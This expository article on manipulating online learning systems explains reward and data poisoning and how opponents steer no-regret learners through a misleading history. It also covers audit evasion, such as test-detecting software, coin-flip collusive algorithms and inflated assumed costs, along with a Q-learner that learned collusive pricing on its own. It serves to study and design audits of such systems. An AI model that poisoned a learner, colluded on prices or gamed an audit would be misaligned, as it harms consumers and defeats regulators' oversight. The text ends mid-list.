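# How adversaries can steer online learners whose learning rules pass an audit

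## Online learners, their update rules and who controls their inputs

An online learner is a system that repeatedly acts, receives feedback and updates itself while in use. Computer scientists call a procedure "online" if it has to make decisions before it has seen all of its input, whether or not it involves the internet. Recommendation services use online learners that update based on clicks and purchases, and firms use them to set prices and bid for advertising space. In *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, Hartline (2026) reviews the theory for economists and notes that sellers on Airbnb, eBay and Amazon already use algorithms for such decisions.

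An online learner's behaviour this week may be a poor guide to its behaviour next month, since every round of feedback can change it. An overseer may therefore prefer to examine the system's learning rule, which stays the same. But the learner's later behaviour also depends on its inputs, and an opponent, a user or a data supplier often controls some of them.

### The rule and the policy it produces

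At any moment the learner has a state, meaning whatever it has stored from the past: the weights of a model, a table of estimates, a set of running totals. A fixed procedure f, the update rule, turns the current state and the new input into the next state:

state(t+1) = f(state(t), input(t))

*Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) describes learners in this form and gives the example of gradient descent. Its state is a vector of model parameters θ, and its input is a data point z. The rule computes the direction in which the model's error on z grows fastest and moves θ a small step the opposite way.

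The learner's policy is how it would act given its current state. Engineers write the update rule f once, but the policy at round t depends on the starting state and every input up to then. After two rounds, for instance, the state is f(f(state(0), input(0)), input(1)). Someone who has read the code of f and knows the starting state therefore can't work out the policy without also knowing the inputs.

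A rule called exponential weights makes the dependence easy to see. The learner keeps a total U(a) of what each action a has paid so far, or would have paid, and plays action a with probability

(1+ε)^(U(a)/h) divided by the sum of the same expression over all actions,

where h is the largest possible payoff in a round and ε is a learning rate. Set ε to 1 and let payoffs be 0 or 1. Each payoff of 1 then doubles an action's weight. Suppose there are three actions, A, B and C, all starting at weight 1. If A pays 1 in each of five rounds and the others pay nothing, A's weight is 32 against 1 and 1, and the learner plays A with probability 32/34, about 94%. Had C been the action that paid, the learner would now play C 94% of the time. The code is identical in the two runs. Hartline makes constructive use of the same fact: one of the algorithms in the review runs several identical copies of a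 learner side by side and feeds them different inputs, because the copies will then generally recommend different actions.

The order of the inputs can also matter. Suppose a gradient-descent learner estimates a single number, starting at 0 and moving halfway towards each new data point. The data 1, 1, 0, 0 take it to 0.5, 0.75, 0.375 and then about 0.19, while the same points in the order 0, 0, 1, 1 leave it at 0.75. With exponential weights, order doesn't affect the final weights, at least when the learner observes the payoffs of all actions, because the weights depend only on each action's total payoff. Five rounds that reward A and five that reward C give A, B and C weights of 32, 1 and 32, whichever block comes first. The order still changes the policies along the way, and the learner acts on those too.

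All this separates online learners from systems whose training is over. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) contrasts attacks on the two. An attacker can provoke a bad action from a trained system by altering what it perceives, for example by changing a few pixels in a video game frame, but this leaves the system's policy unchanged. If the system is still learning, the attacker can try to change the policy itself.

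### External regret and swap regret

Theorists usually judge an update rule by its regret, which compares what the learner earned with what it could have earned on the same feedback. Two versions are common. External regret is how much more the learner would have earned by playing the best single action in every round. To compute swap regret, theorists take all the rounds in which the learner played action A and replace A with whichever single action would have earned the most in those rounds. They do the same for every other action and add up the gains.

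The two can come apart, as ten rounds of play suffice to show:

| Rounds | Learner plays | A pays per round | B pays per round | C pays per round | Learner earns in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 6 to 10 | B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The learner earns 5. Playing only A or only C would also have earned 5, and playing only B would have earned nothing. No single action does better than the learner, so its external regret is 0. If the learner had played C wherever it played B and kept A elsewhere, it would have earned 10, so its swap regret is 5.

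External regret doesn't capture the five wasted rounds because it compares the learner with a single action played in all ten. C does very well in the second half, but a comparison with "always C" also includes the first half, when C earns nothing. Swap regret allows the comparison action to change whenever the learner's own action changes.

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) defines both quantities as totals, as above. Hartline divides by the number of rounds, which turns the 5 into 0.5. Deng, Schneider and Sivan reserve "internal regret" for a slightly weaker notion in which only one action at a time may be replaced by another, whereas Hartline treats internal and swap regret as the same thing. The pricing literature also calls swap regret "calibrated regret".

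A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round falls to zero as the number of rounds grows, though its regret need not be zero at any particular time. The term refers to external regret unless swap regret is named.

Playing whichever action has the best record so far works well when payoffs come from a fixed random source, but it fails against an adversary, as does every other rule without randomness. If the learner's next action is predictable, an adversary can give that action a payoff of 0 and every other action a payoff of 1 in every round. The learner then earns nothing, while at least one action goes unplayed in at least half of the rounds and would have earned at least 1/2 per round on average. Regret per round therefore never falls below 1/2.

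Randomized rules escape this. For exponential weights with k actions over n rounds, Hartline gives an upper bound on expected regret per round of 2h√(ln k / n), provided that the designer sets the learning rate to √(ln k / n). With three actions and payoffs of at most 1, the bound is about 0.21 after 100 rounds and 0.02 after 10,000. (The learning rate for 10,000 rounds would be roughly 0.01, so the value of 1 used earlier for easy arithmetic is far more aggressive than the theory recommends.)

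The regret bound holds for any sequence of payoffs fixed in advance, including one an adversary chose to cause harm. Versions of these rules that draw fresh randomness each round extend the bound to adversaries who react to the learner's earlier actions. However, regret only compares the learner's payoff with the payoffs of other actions on the same sequence, so an adversary can lead a no-regret learner to play a harmful action by giving that action the highest payoff.

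### The game between an optimizer and a learner

Much of the theory concerns a learner that faces another player. In the model of Deng and colleagues, a learner and an optimizer play a game for T rounds. In each round, both choose an action from a finite list at the same time, and the pair of actions determines what each player earns. The optimizer knows that it faces a learner and plans its moves accordingly.

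A mixed strategy is a set of probabilities with which a player picks its actions. A best response to it is an action that earns the other player the most on average against those probabilities. The Stackelberg value of a game is the most that the optimizer can earn per round by publicly and permanently committing to one mixed strategy, given that the other player plays a best response.

In an invented example, an inspector decides each day whether to inspect a contractor's automated system, and the system decides whether to comply with a rule or cheat. The inspector is the optimizer and the system is the learner. The first number in each cell is the inspector's payoff, and the second is the learner's.

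| | Learner complies | Learner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | −1, 0 | −2, −3 |
| Inspector skips | 0, 0 | −4, 1 |

If the inspector inspects with probability p, the learner earns (1 − p) − 3p = 1 − 4p on average by cheating and 0 by complying. The two are equal at p = 1/4. The usual definition of the Stackelberg value breaks ties in favor of the optimizer, here the inspector, so the learner complies and the inspector pays only for the inspections, earning −1/4 per round. This is the Stackelberg value, because the learner would cheat at any lower rate and a higher rate would only add inspection costs.

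Without commitment, the inspector earns less, about −1.33 in the game's Nash equilibrium, where each side's strategy is a best response to the other's. The inspector still inspects a quarter of the time, but the learner cheats a third of the time. Deng and colleagues point out that the Stackelberg value is never lower than the optimizer's payoff in a Nash equilibrium, and is often higher.

An inspector facing a no-regret learner can keep inspecting 30% of the time without announcing a commitment. Cheating then gives the learner 0.2 less per round on average than complying, so a learner that kept cheating in a constant share of the rounds would build up the regret that its update rule prevents. In the long run the learner complies almost always, and the inspector's average payoff is about −0.3. Lowering the inspection rate toward 25% brings that payoff closer to −0.25, but the learner takes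 longer to settle.

Deng and colleagues prove more generally that an optimizer facing any no-regret learner can get as close as it likes to the Stackelberg value per round by repeating one fixed mixed strategy. The proof needs the mild condition that the learner has no weakly dominated action, which is an action that some mixture of the learner's other actions always matches or beats. The Stackelberg value is a natural baseline because any patient opponent can earn roughly that much. An optimizer can earn more in the long run only by varying its play over time.

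### Three ways to control the input

**Ordinary moves.** An opponent in a game controls only its own actions. The learner sees what really happened and receives the payoffs that the game prescribes, so no input is false, but the opponent's moves help determine every payoff in the learner's record. For a broad class of common learning rules, Deng and colleagues show that the running payoff totals for the learner's N actions are essentially enough to predict its next move. They treat those N totals as a state that the opponent can steer through its choice of actions.

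Suppose the inspector in the inspection game skips 100 days in a row. Cheating then has a total payoff of 100 and complying has 0. If the inspector now inspects daily, each inspection lowers the total for cheating by 3, so a learner that chooses the action with the higher total will cheat on 34 inspected days before it switches to complying. This plan would be bad for the inspector, who loses 400 on the skipped days. The example shows only that an opponent can shape the learner's history by honest play and predict how long that history will determine its behaviour.

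**Altered feedback.** The adversary sits between the environment and the learner and changes the signal. In reward poisoning, the environment produces a reward r and the learner receives r + δ. In data poisoning more generally, the adversary replaces a data point from the environment with a different one. The adversary cannot change the update rule f, which runs as its designers wrote it. The altered inputs are false because they report something the environment did not produce.

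The effect of one false input depends on the update rule. Zhang, Ma and colleagues study Q-learning, in which the learner's state is a table of estimates of the long-run reward for each action in each situation. After every step, the learner replaces one entry with a weighted average of the old entry and the new evidence. If the new evidence has weight 0.1, falsely adding 5 to the reward directly adds 0.5 to that entry.

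Learners that observe only the payoff of the action they played (bandit feedback) can be more exposed to manipulation. Hartline describes a standard method that divides each observed payoff by the probability with which the learner chose the action, so that its estimates are correct on average even for actions it rarely tries. If an action played with probability 1/100 pays 1, the learner records 100, and a false addition of 0.5 to that payoff adds another 50. Designers can limit the effect by keeping every action's probability from getting too small, but the learner then spends more time on actions that look poor.

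In the model of Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, the adversary knows the learner's update rule f, its starting state and the data so far, but does not know future data or the distribution behind them. Each alteration to the data incurs a penalty. The adversary can watch how the learner reacts before choosing the next alteration, so Zhang, Zhu and Lessard consider poisoning of online learners potentially more severe than poisoning of a training set that the learner processes all at once. They treat the attack as a control problem in which the learner is the system being controlled.

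**Chosen or reordered inputs.** A data supplier who cannot forge anything may still decide which genuine items reach the learner, or when. Checking the items one by one will not reveal this, because each item is true and only the selection or order is misleading. The learner that moves halfway towards each data point ended at 0.19 or 0.75 on the same four measurements, depending on their order. If a supplier held back the zeros and sent four genuine measurements of 1, the learner would end at 0.94.

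Zhang, Zhu and Lessard mention a parallel line of research on "online teaching", where a teacher uses the same power to help the learner, choosing a sequence of training examples that makes it improve faster. The method can also steer a learner toward a bad target.

These categories are harder to tell apart when the feedback comes from people. Zhang, Ma and colleagues imagine a chatbot that greets a user with a compliment and learns from the tone of the reply. A hostile user feigns anger, and the system records a negative reward. They count this as manipulated feedback, and the reward does misrepresent how the user feels. But nobody tampered with the user's message, and someone who really was offended might have typed the same words.

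Microsoft's chatbot Tay is an early public case. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within 16 hours, after a group of users had deliberately taught it racist and misogynistic remarks. For many of the offensive tweets, users simply exploited a "repeat after me" function, and outsiders do not know whether Tay had learned that function or Microsoft had built it in.

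## What an audit of a learning rule establishes

A policy-level audit checks how an online learner behaves at one moment, so its findings start to go out of date with the next update. The exponential-weights learner from the previous section had come to play A 94% of the time and C only 3%, so an auditor worried about C might approve it. If only C yields a payoff from then on, and each payoff raises C's weight by 1%, the learner plays C about 8% of the time after 100 rounds and about 81% after 500.

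Repeated checks help if the learner changes slowly. In this example, no weight can move by more than 1% in a round, so the auditor can estimate how long the approval will hold. But a busy service that updates on every click may run 500 rounds in a minute. A finding about the update rule still applies even after those rounds.

### Three ways to check a pricing algorithm

One detailed proposal for such an audit comes from competition policy. Regulators worry that pricing algorithms will arrive at prices higher than competition would produce. US courts generally want evidence of an agreement between firms before they find illegal collusion, and algorithms can reach high prices without communicating. The economist Joseph Harrington therefore suggested in 2018 that the law could prohibit algorithms with certain properties. He discussed finding those properties by reading an algorithm's source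 code or by running the algorithm on simulated inputs. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, criticize both methods and propose a statistical test on data that the algorithm logs while in use.

**Reading the code** requires expensive experts and may expose a developer's trade secrets. If the algorithm is a deep neural network, the code also reveals little about how it will behave. Hartline also describes a Q-learning algorithm that was programmed only to maximize its own profit but learned a tit-for-tat strategy that kept prices high. A reader of its code would have found no intent to collude. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) describes a stricter version of this method, in which the regulator publishes a formal specification and sellers submit a proof that their algorithm meets it. Such a proof can cover every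 possible sequence of inputs, but only for the property in the specification.

**Simulated testing** can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. An online learner responds to its whole history, and with ten prices and two outcomes per round (a sale or no sale), there are more than 10^26 possible histories after 20 rounds. The inputs a regulator thinks to test may also differ from those the algorithm receives in the market. A seller could also hide collusive behaviour from the test. Hartline and colleagues point to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran cleanly when their software detected a test.

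**Testing logged data** doesn't require the auditor to have the source code or guess the inputs, since the log contains the inputs that occurred. But it shows only how the algorithm behaved in one market in the past, and gives no direct evidence about how it would respond to other inputs.

### How the test on logged data works

In the model of Hartline and colleagues, a seller chooses one of k price levels each round and pays a fixed cost c per unit. Demand at price p, written x(p), is between 0 and 1 and depends on the buyers and on the other sellers' prices. The seller earns (p − c) × x(p).

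The audit's standard for non-collusion is that a seller approximately best responds to its market, whatever the other sellers do. Any seller can meet this standard on its own. The standard also allows prices to move together. For example, if all hotels in a business district charge more on weekdays because demand is higher, each may be making its best response. The test uses calibrated (swap) regret to measure how far a seller is from best responding.

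One of their examples shows why external regret would be too lenient. Two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2. Each buyer's value for each product is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The buyer chooses the product whose value exceeds its price by more, or buys nothing if neither value exceeds the price. Competition leads to prices of about 0.50 and 0.55, while the sellers could earn more in total by colluding at about 0.60 and 0.66.

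Now suppose seller 1 can recognize buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less. It charges them 0.30 and charges everyone else 0.66, the price seller 2 always charges. Seller 1 earns about 0.178 per buyer. It would have earned about 0.177 at the best single price, about 0.52, so it has no external regret even though it never undercuts its rival on the buyers they could compete for. It does have calibrated regret, because it would have earned about 0.013 more per buyer by charging 0.60 wherever it charged 0.66.

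Even without private information, an opponent can lead some learners with low external regret into high prices, as Hartline and colleagues show in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*. In simulations reported in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026), two standard external-regret algorithms settled at competitive prices, but the paper also proves that low external regret permits arbitrarily high prices.

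**The log.** For every round, the seller records the probability that its algorithm would post each price, the price it posted and the demand at that price. The auditor has to trust that the algorithm drew the price from those probabilities. Hartline and colleagues suggest that cryptography can enforce this.

**Estimating regret.** Regret depends on what other prices would have earned, but nobody observed the demand at those prices. The auditor therefore estimates demand in each round the way bandit learners do. The estimate for the posted price is the observed demand divided by the probability that the seller posts that price, and the estimate for every other price is 0. If the seller posts 0.50 with probability 0.2 and demand at that price is 0.4, the estimate for 0.50 is 2 in one round out of five and 0 in the others, which averages to the correct 0.4.

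The auditor then takes each pair of prices p and q and calculates how much the seller would have gained by charging q wherever it charged p:

gain(p → q) = average over all rounds of π(p) × [(q − c) × x(q) − (p − c) × x(p)]

Here π(p) is the probability of posting p in that round, and x is the estimated demand. For each p, the auditor takes the gain from the best replacement q, then adds up these gains over all p to get the estimated calibrated regret.

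The regulator usually doesn't know the seller's cost c, which appears in the formula, so it sets a range of possible costs. The auditor then uses the one that gives the seller the lowest regret. Hartline and colleagues therefore call their standard "plausible" non-collusion. They accept that a seller can pass by acting as if its costs were higher than they are, or by ignoring information that would have led it to lower its prices. They argue that human sellers can do the same, and that courts don't try to find out what those sellers are thinking.

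The auditor adds an error margin to its estimate of the seller's regret, and the seller passes if the total is at most twice a target level. The margin is larger when the seller rarely posts some prices, so a seller can't pass by revealing too little. With enough data, a seller whose true regret is at or below the target passes with high probability, and a seller whose regret is at least twice the target at every cost in the range fails with high probability. Sellers between these two cases may pass or fail.

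An algorithm that rarely or never tries some prices has to be modified before it can pass. Hartline and colleagues have it post a random price in a small share of rounds and run normally in the rest. To give each of ten prices a probability of at least 1%, it would post a random price in a tenth of its rounds. If the highest price is 1, they can guarantee that this raises regret by at most 0.1. That limit is nearly eight times the 0.013 at stake in the two-seller example, although the actual increase may be much smaller.

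Passing means that, for at least one cost the regulator considers possible, the seller's prices were close to the best responses to the demand in the log. Failing does not prove collusion, because a seller with a poor algorithm can also have high regret. Hartline and colleagues think it fair to fail such a seller because good algorithms are readily available.

The test also cannot certify the algorithm itself. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline and colleagues imagine a seller who secretly flips a coin at the start and runs a collusive algorithm on heads and a competitive one on tails. If the coin lands tails, the log is identical to a competitive seller's. They prove that no method can reliably estimate an algorithm's regret over all its possible runs from one log, however long. A passed test shows only that regret was low in this run, whereas a proof about the update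 rule can establish that it will stay low on future inputs. A regulator can partly compensate by requiring the seller to keep passing the test.

### Prices never posted and costs never disclosed

The original test requires every price to have some chance of being posted in every round. But sellers may have good reasons to rule out some prices. A shop might always charge 2.99 and never 3.00, or know that certain prices would not suit its customers. The 2025 refinement by Hartline and colleagues drops the requirement, so the auditor has to reason about prices for which there is no data.

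Suppose a seller never posts its highest price. Demand there might be zero or as high as at the next price down, and the log would look the same either way. The auditor therefore uses pessimistic calibrated regret, the highest regret compatible with the log. Since demand does not rise when the price goes up, the auditor assumes that an untried price would have sold as much as the nearest lower price the seller did try. If the seller tried no lower price, the auditor assumes that every buyer would have bought.

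These assumptions have little effect when the gap is small. A shop that charges 2.99 and never 3.00 has a possible regret of one cent per sale. The effect is much larger when the gap is wide. If seller 1 in the two-seller market only ever charged 0.60, the auditor would have to assume that 0.55 would have sold to every buyer and earned 0.45 each, more than twice what the seller could have made. The seller would fail even if 0.60 had been the right price. In practice, a seller still has to try prices across most of the range to pass. Hartline and colleagues prove that no method can be more lenient while still reliably failing sellers with persistent regret.

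They also tested how much the regulator's ignorance of costs matters. They ran a simulation 100 times in which the same two sellers each used a simple Q-learning algorithm for a million rounds, choosing among 19 prices from 0.05 to 0.95. In most runs the sellers settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65. They earned 0.169 and 0.122 per round, compared with 0.159 and 0.114 at the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55.

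At seller 1's true cost of 0.1, the estimated regret was about 0.012. At an assumed cost of 0.3, it was only about 0.003. If the threshold were 0.006, a regulator who knew the cost would flag the seller, but one who thought the cost could be 0.3 would not. Regret is lower at the higher assumed cost because seller 1 charged 0.60. Given the demand it faced and a rival charging 0.65, that is the best price for a seller with a cost of 0.26, while a seller with a cost of 0.1 does best at about 0.52. Nobody had given the algorithm a false cost, but it had arrived at prices that would have been competitive for a less efficient firm.

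Hartline and colleagues conclude that a regulator may have to investigate what costs are reasonable in the industry rather than rely on the test alone. If a third party supplies the algorithm, the regulator could also require a log of the cost the seller entered.

The simulation compares regret estimates with a threshold but omits the error margin of the full test. If the algorithm spread its 1% of exploration evenly over the 19 prices, the published formula would give a margin of about 150 at 95% confidence, in a market where no seller can earn as much as 1 per round. Every seller would therefore fail the full test, including competitive ones. Reducing the margin to 0.006 would take roughly 600 trillion rounds. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that their bound requires a lot of data and recommend the method for online markets with very frequent transactions. A better analysis might reduce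 the requirement, but for now the guarantee is impractical for an algorithm that explores this little.

### What low regret leaves open

Even an exact measurement of a learner's regret omits any loss that false feedback conceals. If action A pays 1 and action C pays 0, but an adversary switches the two signals, a learner that plays C for 100 rounds has no external or swap regret according to the feedback it received, although it has lost 100 compared with playing A. The pricing test has the same weakness, because fake orders would enter the log as demand. A guarantee about the learner's real losses requires a limit on how much of the feedback an adversary can alter.

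Regret also counts only the learner's own payoffs. In the inspection game of the previous section, a learner that cheats every day has no regret if the inspector never inspects, although the inspector loses 4 a day. The pricing test also leaves out consumers' losses. It protects consumers only to the extent that individual sellers' best responses keep prices competitive. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) argues that a coalition can coordinate its bids without any member showing more regret than an honest seller in a noisy market.

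Finally, regret compares the learner's payoff with what another action would have earned against the moves the other players actually made. Those players might have moved differently if the learner had taken that action.

Suppose a learner and a rival each charge a high or a low price, and the learner earns the following amounts per round.

| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
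| Learner charges high | 3 | 0 |
| Learner charges low | 5 | 1 |

The rival always copies the learner's previous price. If the learner always charges the low price, the rival does too from the second round on, and the learner earns 1 per round. A high price would have earned 0 against those same low prices, so the learner has no regret. But if the learner had always charged the high price, the rival would have copied it, and the learner would have earned 3 per round.

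### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that ordinary regret loses much of its meaning against an opponent who reacts. Regret compares the learner's moves with alternatives, but assumes the opponent would still have responded to the moves the learner actually made. A learner can even achieve low regret by making the alternatives look bad. If some action always leads the opponent to make every action equally bad in the next round, a learner that keeps playing it has almost no regret, because no alternative does better in the comparison.

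They propose policy regret instead, which is the learner's total loss minus the total loss it would have suffered by playing the best alternative sequence from the beginning, with the opponent reacting to that sequence. The alternatives are usually the sequences that repeat a single action. In the example above, the learner that always charges the low price has a policy regret of about 2 per round. If the opponent's moves do not depend on the learner's past actions, policy regret and external regret are the same.

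No learner can keep policy regret low against every opponent who reacts. The proof by Arora and colleagues uses an opponent with a very long memory. Let y be an action that the learner might play in round 1, and let p be the probability that it does. The learner loses nothing in round 1. In every later round, it loses 1 if its first action was y and 0 otherwise, regardless of what it has played since.

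The learner's expected loss is then about p per round forever. It would have lost nothing by repeating any action other than y from the start, so its policy regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. With three actions, the opponent can choose a y for which p is at least 1/3. A better learning rule doesn't help, because the damage is done before the learner has received any information. The learner's ordinary regret is zero, since all actions have the same loss within each round.

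An opponent who knows the update rule can also do harm in less artificial ways. Arora and colleagues consider EXP3, a widely used bandit version of exponential weights. The opponent runs a copy of EXP3 and sets each action's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 is about to play it. Actions that EXP3 is more likely to play therefore have higher losses, which pushes its choices towards an even spread over all actions. With three actions, EXP3 loses about 1/3 per round, while the average loss of a learner that always played the same action against this opponent would fall to zero.

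Low policy regret is possible if the opponent remembers only the learner's last m actions. Arora and colleagues repeat each action for a block of more than m rounds and give the learning algorithm only the block's average loss. The opponent's reaction to actions from earlier blocks affects at most the first m rounds, so the losses in the remaining rounds come from repeating the current action. The learner updates less often as a result, which weakens the bound. With a standard bandit algorithm, whose bound on total regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds T, the method gives a bound on policy regret that grows with T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, the bound is 1,000 for total regret and 10,000 for policy regret.

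The guarantee therefore depends on a fact about the opponent that an auditor cannot find in the learner's code. The auditor cannot establish it from a long log either, because the opponent may react only to something the learner has not yet done.

A regulator doesn't always want low policy regret, either. Against the copying rival, the learner achieves it by always charging the high price. A low price would earn 5 instead of 3 against a high-priced rival, so the learner has an ordinary regret of 2 per round and would fail the pricing audit. Hartline and colleagues regard such outcomes as collusion, and algorithms designed for low policy regret as problematic in pricing. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) instead criticizes external regret as meaningful only when the opponent does not react. The disagreement is partly about purpose, since a firm that wants its learner to do well should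 care how rivals would respond, whereas a regulator doesn't want sellers to profit from that response.

### Change plans for medical devices

Two official schemes let a regulator or assessor approve a system's future changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before they go on sale, and a manufacturer that later makes a significant change may need to apply again. The manufacturer can instead describe future changes in its original application, in a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each.

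The FDA issued its final guidance for devices that use AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the planned changes, describe the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and assess their impact. The cover of the 2024 version labels its recommendations nonbinding. The guidance covers changes that software makes automatically as well as those that staff make, as the National Law Review notes, so a device that keeps learning in use can have a plan.

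*Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) lists four parts of the method: data management, re-training, performance evaluation and update procedures. Re-training and update procedures concern the update rule, since they determine how new data change the device and how the new version reaches users. Data management concerns the inputs. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the data should be representative and the changes must stay within the device's intended use.

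Performance evaluation adds a policy-level check to the approval of a learning rule, which makes it stronger than approval alone, because the manufacturer tests the changed device as well as the procedure that changed it. If altered or badly chosen data have made the device worse, the evaluation can reveal this before patients are affected, provided that the test cases are independent of the bad data and include the situations where the device now fails. Requiring representative data can also expose a supplier who withholds one kind of case, which checking individual records would miss. The requirement protects less against a supplier who alters a few records without changing the overall mix of patients.

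### The EU AI Act on systems that continue to learn

The EU AI Act has separate provisions on the inputs and on future changes. They apply to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes certain uses in employment, education and law enforcement, as well as AI in some regulated products.

Under Article 43, a high-risk system must undergo a conformity assessment, a check against the act's requirements, and a new one after any substantial modification. For a system that continues to learn after it goes on the market, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain the technical measures that will keep the system in compliance. As with the FDA's plans, an assessor can thus approve a process of change instead of each new version.

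If a system continues to learn, Article 15 requires its provider to develop it in a way that removes or reduces, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which the act calls feedback loops. A hiring system, for example, might learn only from the careers of people it recommended, and so get no data showing that it was wrong about the others. Article 15 also requires resilience against unauthorized third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, which the article describes as manipulation of the training data set.

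These requirements do not apply yet because the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.

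Article 15 goes further than a regret test because it covers the source of the data as well as the system's response to it. Its wording best fits an outsider who tampers with a data set. Live feedback arguably becomes training data when a system learns from it, so false rewards could also count as poisoning. The article is harder to apply to a rival that steers a pricing algorithm by setting its own prices, because the rival needs no unauthorized access and every price the algorithm observes is genuine.

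## Steering a no-regret learner through ordinary moves in a game

A rival that sets its own prices adds only genuine data to a learner's record, but it can choose those prices to influence what the learner does later. An optimizer that repeats one mixed strategy earns about the Stackelberg value per round (see the first section). Against many standard no-regret rules, it can earn more in some games by giving the learner a misleading history and then exploiting it.

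### Learners that follow the cumulative record

The vulnerable rules are mean-based, meaning they almost always play the action with the highest total payoff so far. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) introduced and defined the term. Let T be the number of rounds and γ a small number. A learner is γ-mean-based if, whenever one action's total payoff trails another's by more than γT, the learner plays the trailing action with probability at most γ. It is mean-based if γ shrinks towards zero as T grows. For example, with 1,000 rounds and γ = 0.05, the learner plays an action that is more than 50 points behind with probability at most 5%.

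The common versions of multiplicative weights, follow-the-perturbed-leader and EXP3 meet this definition. Multiplicative weights is another name for the exponential-weights rule from the first section. Follow-the-perturbed-leader adds random noise to each action's total and plays the action with the highest result. EXP3, the bandit rule from the previous section, uses estimated totals.

A mean-based learner gives old payoffs as much weight as new ones, so it can keep playing an outdated action long after the optimizer has changed its behaviour, as in the inspection game.

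### A game in which the optimizer earns more than the Stackelberg value

Deng and colleagues prove that the optimizer can gain a constant amount per round from this delay. In their example game, the optimizer has two actions and the learner has three. Each cell lists the optimizer's payoff, then the learner's. The learner's payoff for Left against Top is 0.1 here, but in the original game it is a small number that depends on γ.

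| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer gains only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. But a learner that expected Bottom would play Mid, where it gets a payoff of 1, instead of Right, where it gets 0.

To find the Stackelberg value, suppose the optimizer commits to playing Bottom with probability q and Top otherwise. The learner's average payoffs are then:

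- Left: 0.1(1 − q) − q = 0.1 − 1.1q
- Mid: −(1 − q) + q = 2q − 1
- Right: 0

Left is the best response if q is below 1/11, Right if q is between 1/11 and 1/2, and Mid if q is above 1/2. The optimizer earns 0 against Left and −2 against Mid. Against Right it earns −2(1 − q) + 2q = 4q − 2, which reaches 0 at q = 1/2 and is negative below that. No commitment earns more than 0, so the Stackelberg value is 0.

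The two play 1,000 rounds. The learner starts with Left and then always chooses the action with the highest total. The optimizer plays Top 500 times and then Bottom 500 times.

| Rounds | Optimizer plays | Learner plays | Left's total at the end | Mid's total at the end | Right's total at the end | Optimizer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 500 | Top | Left | 50 | −500 | 0 | 0 |
| 501 to 550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −450 | 0 | 0 |
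| 551 to 1,000 | Bottom | Right | −450 | 0 | 0 | 900 |

In the first half, each round of Top adds 0.1 to Left's total and takes 1 from Mid's. Left leads throughout, so the learner plays it and the optimizer loses nothing. When the optimizer switches to Bottom, Left's total falls by 1 per round, and its lead of 50 is gone by about round 550. Mid is now the learner's best response, but its total is still −450 and rises by only 1 per round, so it doesn't catch up with Right until round 1,000. For those 450 rounds, the learner plays Right and the optimizer earns 2 per round, or 900 in all.

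**External regret.** The learner earned 500 × 0.1 = 50 in the first 500 rounds, lost 50 in the next 50 rounds, and earned nothing in the last 450, for a total of 0. Always playing Left would have earned 50 − 500 = −450, always playing Mid would have earned −500 + 500 = 0, and always playing Right would have earned 0. No single action would have done better than the learner, so its external regret is 0 and it passes an audit for external regret.

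**Swap regret.** In the 550 rounds where the learner played Left, it earned 0 overall. Right would also have earned 0, and Mid would have earned −500 + 50 = −450, so replacing Left gains nothing. In the 450 rounds where it played Right, the optimizer always played Bottom, and Mid would have earned 1 each time. The swap regret is therefore 450, or 0.45 per round. An audit of swap regret, such as the pricing test in the previous section, could detect the problem.

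A real exponential-weights learner reacts less sharply than this one. With the learning rate recommended for 1,000 rounds, Left's lead of 50 makes the learner only about 2.3 times as likely to play Left as Right, so the same plan earns the optimizer about 0.26 per round instead of 0.9. The plan earns about 0.80 per round in a game of 100,000 rounds, with the learning rate set for that length and the plan still split into equal halves. Deng and colleagues let the learner's payoff for Left against Top shrink as the game gets longer, and the optimizer's average then approaches 1 per round.

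The optimizer also has to know when the game will end. If it kept playing Bottom after round 1,000, Mid would take the lead and the optimizer would lose 2 per round. Starting again with Top would also lose it a lot, because Left is 450 behind and gains only 0.1 per round of Top, and the optimizer would lose 2 in each of those rounds while the learner played Right. It could instead alternate between Top and Bottom, earn about 0 per round from then on, and keep its 900.

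Not every game allows this. Deng and colleagues prove that an optimizer can't beat the Stackelberg value by a constant amount per round in the following cases:

- **The learner has low swap regret.** A later section explains why this protects it.
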